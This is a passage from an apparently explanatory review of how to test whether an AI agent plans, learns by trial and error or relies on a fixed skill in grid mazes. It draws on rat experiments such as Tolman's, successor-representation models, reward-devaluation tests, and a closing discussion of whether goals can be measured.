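| Planner | 8, 8, 8 | 14.3, 9.5, 8 |

On its first trial, the learner averages 12 moves north or south before it reaches the gap, plus about 3.2 bumps and six other steps. Its last move in each cell beside the wall must have led towards the gap, so repeating those moves removes all the wandering at once.

The planner's first trial with a hidden wall takes 10, 13, 16 or 18 steps, depending on which rows it happens to try. If the planner takes 10 steps, it hasn't tested the two northern rows, and its map still shows a possible six-step route there. It tries that route on the second trial, hits the wall twice more and needs 14 steps.

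When the wall is visible, a well-trained skill matches the planner on every trial. When the wall is hidden, the learner does better than the planner on the second trial, even though it compares no routes. The planner sometimes leaves a route that has just worked for one it has never tried. This is its most distinctive behaviour, but a learned habit of exploring could produce it too.

*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. The experiment included 18 people, nine rats and several simulated learners in a maze with a hidden goal. The layout changed 25 times, with ten trials on each layout. The simulated planners did best overall, but they too had to explore after each change because their maps were out of date. Model-free learners often stayed near the blocked route.

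People and rats most resembled a learner of another kind, which uses a successor representation. It stores $M(s,s')$, a measure of how much time it expects to spend in place $s'$ after starting from $s$, with later visits counting for less. It combines this with the reward $R(s')$ at each place:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

This learner can update the value of every place as soon as a reward changes, without searching. It was the best of the three models for 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. Any test for planning therefore has to rule it out as well.

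### What the animal experiments could establish

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats a short, a medium and a long route to food. The short and medium routes shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, rats tended to turn back and take the long route straight away, which Tolman and Honzik called insight. A rat that fell back on its next-best habit would have tried the medium route.

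The experiment is good evidence that the rats had learned how the routes connect, but not that they compared routes when they reached the block. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) showed that a simulated rat can learn this kind of detour by spreading a signal from the food back through a network of remembered places.

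Tolman's best-known shortcut experiment has replicated poorly. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats on a winding path to food, then blocked it and opened 18 new paths. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the one that led most directly to the food's old position. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments of this type and found shortcutting above chance in only 17%. Animals more often favoured paths next to the one they had learned.

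The original experiment had a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have found the shortcut by walking towards the light. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual version without such a cue, and the participants didn't choose the most direct corridor. But Duvelle and Grieves found that the light rarely guided choices in the replications, so it may not explain the original result. The original scoring was also lenient. A choice counted only when the rat ran to the end of a path, and by then every rat had partly explored several others, so an experiment on an AI agent should record its first move.

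Latent learning is learning that shows only once there is a reason to use it. In another of Tolman and Honzik's experiments, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors quickly fell to the level of rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the maze without a food reward. But a successor representation could explain this, because the rats could have learned which places follow which before any of them had value.

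Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the current value of its result. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the food unattractive. They return the lever but supply no food, so the rat can't learn from new results. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes experiments that pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. After extensive training, animals often keep pressing, which suggests a habit. Another version lets the rat eat its fill before the test. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018) explains that researchers treat weaker pressing afterwards as evidence of a model-based response.

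A change in behaviour shows that the rat's action depends on the outcome's current value. It doesn't show planning, because a successor representation also adapts to a changed reward, as *Predictive representations* (2024) points out. To tell the two apart, the review describes comparing a change in the rewards with a change in where a familiar step leads while the rewards stay the same. A planner adapts to both changes without retracing the whole route. A successor representation adapts to the changed rewards but needs new experience to adapt to the changed step, because $M$ is out of date. A model-free learner adapts to neither change.

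### Six tests

Another experiment erases the context after the fifth trial by replacing every trial since the wall appeared with equally long records from the open grid. If the wall is visible, the skill and the planner still need eight steps, while the learner goes back to about 21. If the wall is hidden, the planner also loses its progress, so the test shows only that an agent relies on recent experience. Ma and colleagues' interrupted bandit experiment is similar to this test, but a bandit task involves no route planning.

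One experiment changes the order of the experience in the context. Shuffling individual steps produces records unlike any in training, which was a weakness of Chen and colleagues' order tests on bandits. A more natural version shows two half-trips, one from the start to the gap and one from the gap to the goal, several times each. A learner that updates its values once, as experience arrives, can give the start a value only if the gap-to-goal half came first. A planner can join the halves in either order, but so can a learner that replays its experience, so only a failure is informative.

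*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that changes a reward after the agent has learned it. The agent first learns that one end of a grid gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2. The first reward then drops to 1, and the agent restarts repeatedly beside it, where a one-way passage keeps it from exploring elsewhere. Finally, the agent starts from the middle. A good planner heads for the other end at once, while a model-free learner needs many more trips.

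In a 25×4 grid, the planner switched immediately even when its model learned ten times more slowly. Q-learning lost the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps before it had fully switched. But an agent can plan and still fail this test. MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches with a learned model, didn't switch at once on a different task, though it did much better than a model-free method.

These agents learned by updating their weights. To test an in-context learner, the experimenter would put the first two phases in its context. A network that looks for the highest recent reward might pass this test, so the better destination should be reachable only by joining parts of earlier trips. To rule out a successor representation, a second version should close a familiar passage instead of changing a reward.

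**Allowing more computation** before acting should improve a planner's route if its search was too short. In *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026), doubling the search depth in a box-pushing game cut the average time per game from 306 units to 45, including planning time. Bush and colleagues came closest to testing this on a planner that emerged in training, by forcing the agent to pause. If an agent reads its own record, the pause must be left out of it, because standing still looks just like bumping into a wall. More computation can also help a network that performs value updates, so an improvement doesn't prove that the agent searches.

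Blocking stored results takes two separate interventions. The first lets the decision use only memories of the agent's present cell. This should stop a planner that works out its route at the moment of decision, but not a simple learner that repeats its last move from that cell. The second prevents memories from exchanging information as the network reads them. This should stop a background planner, which has to link those memories in advance, but not the simple learner.

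Fang and Rajan's experiments are close to the first intervention. They also found that, in the grid, memories in the first layer attended mostly to memories from nearby places, while those in the second layer attended mostly to memories from places further away. An experimenter could try the second intervention in each layer separately.

**An unfamiliar kind of obstacle would also help tell them apart.** For example, one cell could carry the agent straight to the far side of the wall. A planner that steps on it once can include it in any later route, if its map can represent such a jump. The learner will use it again only from places where it has already reached the reward that way, and an agent relying on the skill will use it only by accident. AdA's failures on tool tasks are the closest result for an in-context learner. Labiosa and Hanna compared a reactive network with a planner on a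 mixture of trained and untrained layouts, and the planner reached the goal much faster. But they gave the planner an accurate model of every layout, so it didn't have to discover anything about them.

| Test | Fixed skill | Trial-and-error learner | Planner | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the trials since the change | Unaffected | Starts again | Starts again only if the wall is hidden | Ma and colleagues' interrupted bandit |
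| Swap the order of two half-trips | Unaffected | May join them in only one order | Joins them in either order | Chen and colleagues' reordered bandit records |
| Move the reward without new attempts | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place at first | Goes to the new place at once | van Seijen and colleagues, for learning in the weights |
| Allow more computation | Unaffected | Unaffected, unless it updates values | Finds better routes if time was short | Bush and colleagues' forced pauses |
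| Block stored results | Unaffected | Needs only memories of its present cell | Fails if the block hides what it uses | Fang and Rajan, for blocks at the decision |
| Use an unfamiliar obstacle | Usually fails | Finds a way slowly, if at all | Adapts if its model can represent it | AdA's tool tasks |

### How the tests can mislead

Many agents draw on more than one source. Labiosa and Hanna trained a controller to choose between a reactive network and searches of different depths. In mazes, about half its choices were reactive and nearly all the rest were deep searches. An average over all mazes would make this agent look like a weak planner, when it plans in some situations and reacts in others. Experimenters should report results for familiar and unfamiliar situations separately.

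The mixture can also change during training. When Labiosa and Hanna kept training the reactive network on the planner's moves, the controller eventually stopped planning. The agent still performed well, so testing it only at the end would not have revealed that planning had produced the skill.

To test an agent on something new, experimenters need to know what it has already seen. They can know this for a small network trained from scratch, and they can train two copies that differ only in whether their tasks included a certain obstacle. It is much harder to know what a language model has seen when it was trained on a large part of the internet. Inventing new rules for each test helps, but the model may still have learned a general method for that kind of puzzle.

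Probes have a different weakness, since a decoder may find the goal's position in a network's activity merely because the network has just read a record that contains it. A better test is to change the position encoded in that activity and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as Bush and colleagues did with their agent's plans.

### Can these tests measure a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard) gives several reasons for doubting both behavioural and internal measures of goals. Judging an agent by how well its actions serve a proposed goal is uninformative when every action serves that goal equally well. If the wall had no gap, for instance, an agent trying to reach the goal would do no better than one wandering at random.

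The comparison also becomes very difficult when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for cheese and one walks away, the other has to judge whether this is a bluff. An observer can't identify the best move without assuming what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the agent has problems too, because different systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. Part of the goal may also lie outside the agent. For example, if cheese is the only yellow thing around, a mouse that looks for anything yellow may reliably find cheese without representing it.

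Rajcic and Søgaard tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to predict each network's task from its raw weights, but these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, which seems too strong. Giving each network a few examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned, so the weights must contain the information in a form the classifiers couldn't detect.

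They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead, but accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The six tests avoid some of these difficulties because they measure how an agent adapts, which doesn't require a complete description of its goal.

The objection applies more strongly to the reward test. If an agent keeps going to the old place after the reward there has fallen, it may be unable to plan, or it may be planning routes there because its goal is to reach that cell rather than to collect the most reward. Both goals led to the same trips until the reward changed. The experimenter should first check that the agent changes its destination after experiencing a change in reward on ordinary trips. If it does, its failure to change destination without new trips is better evidence that it doesn't plan.
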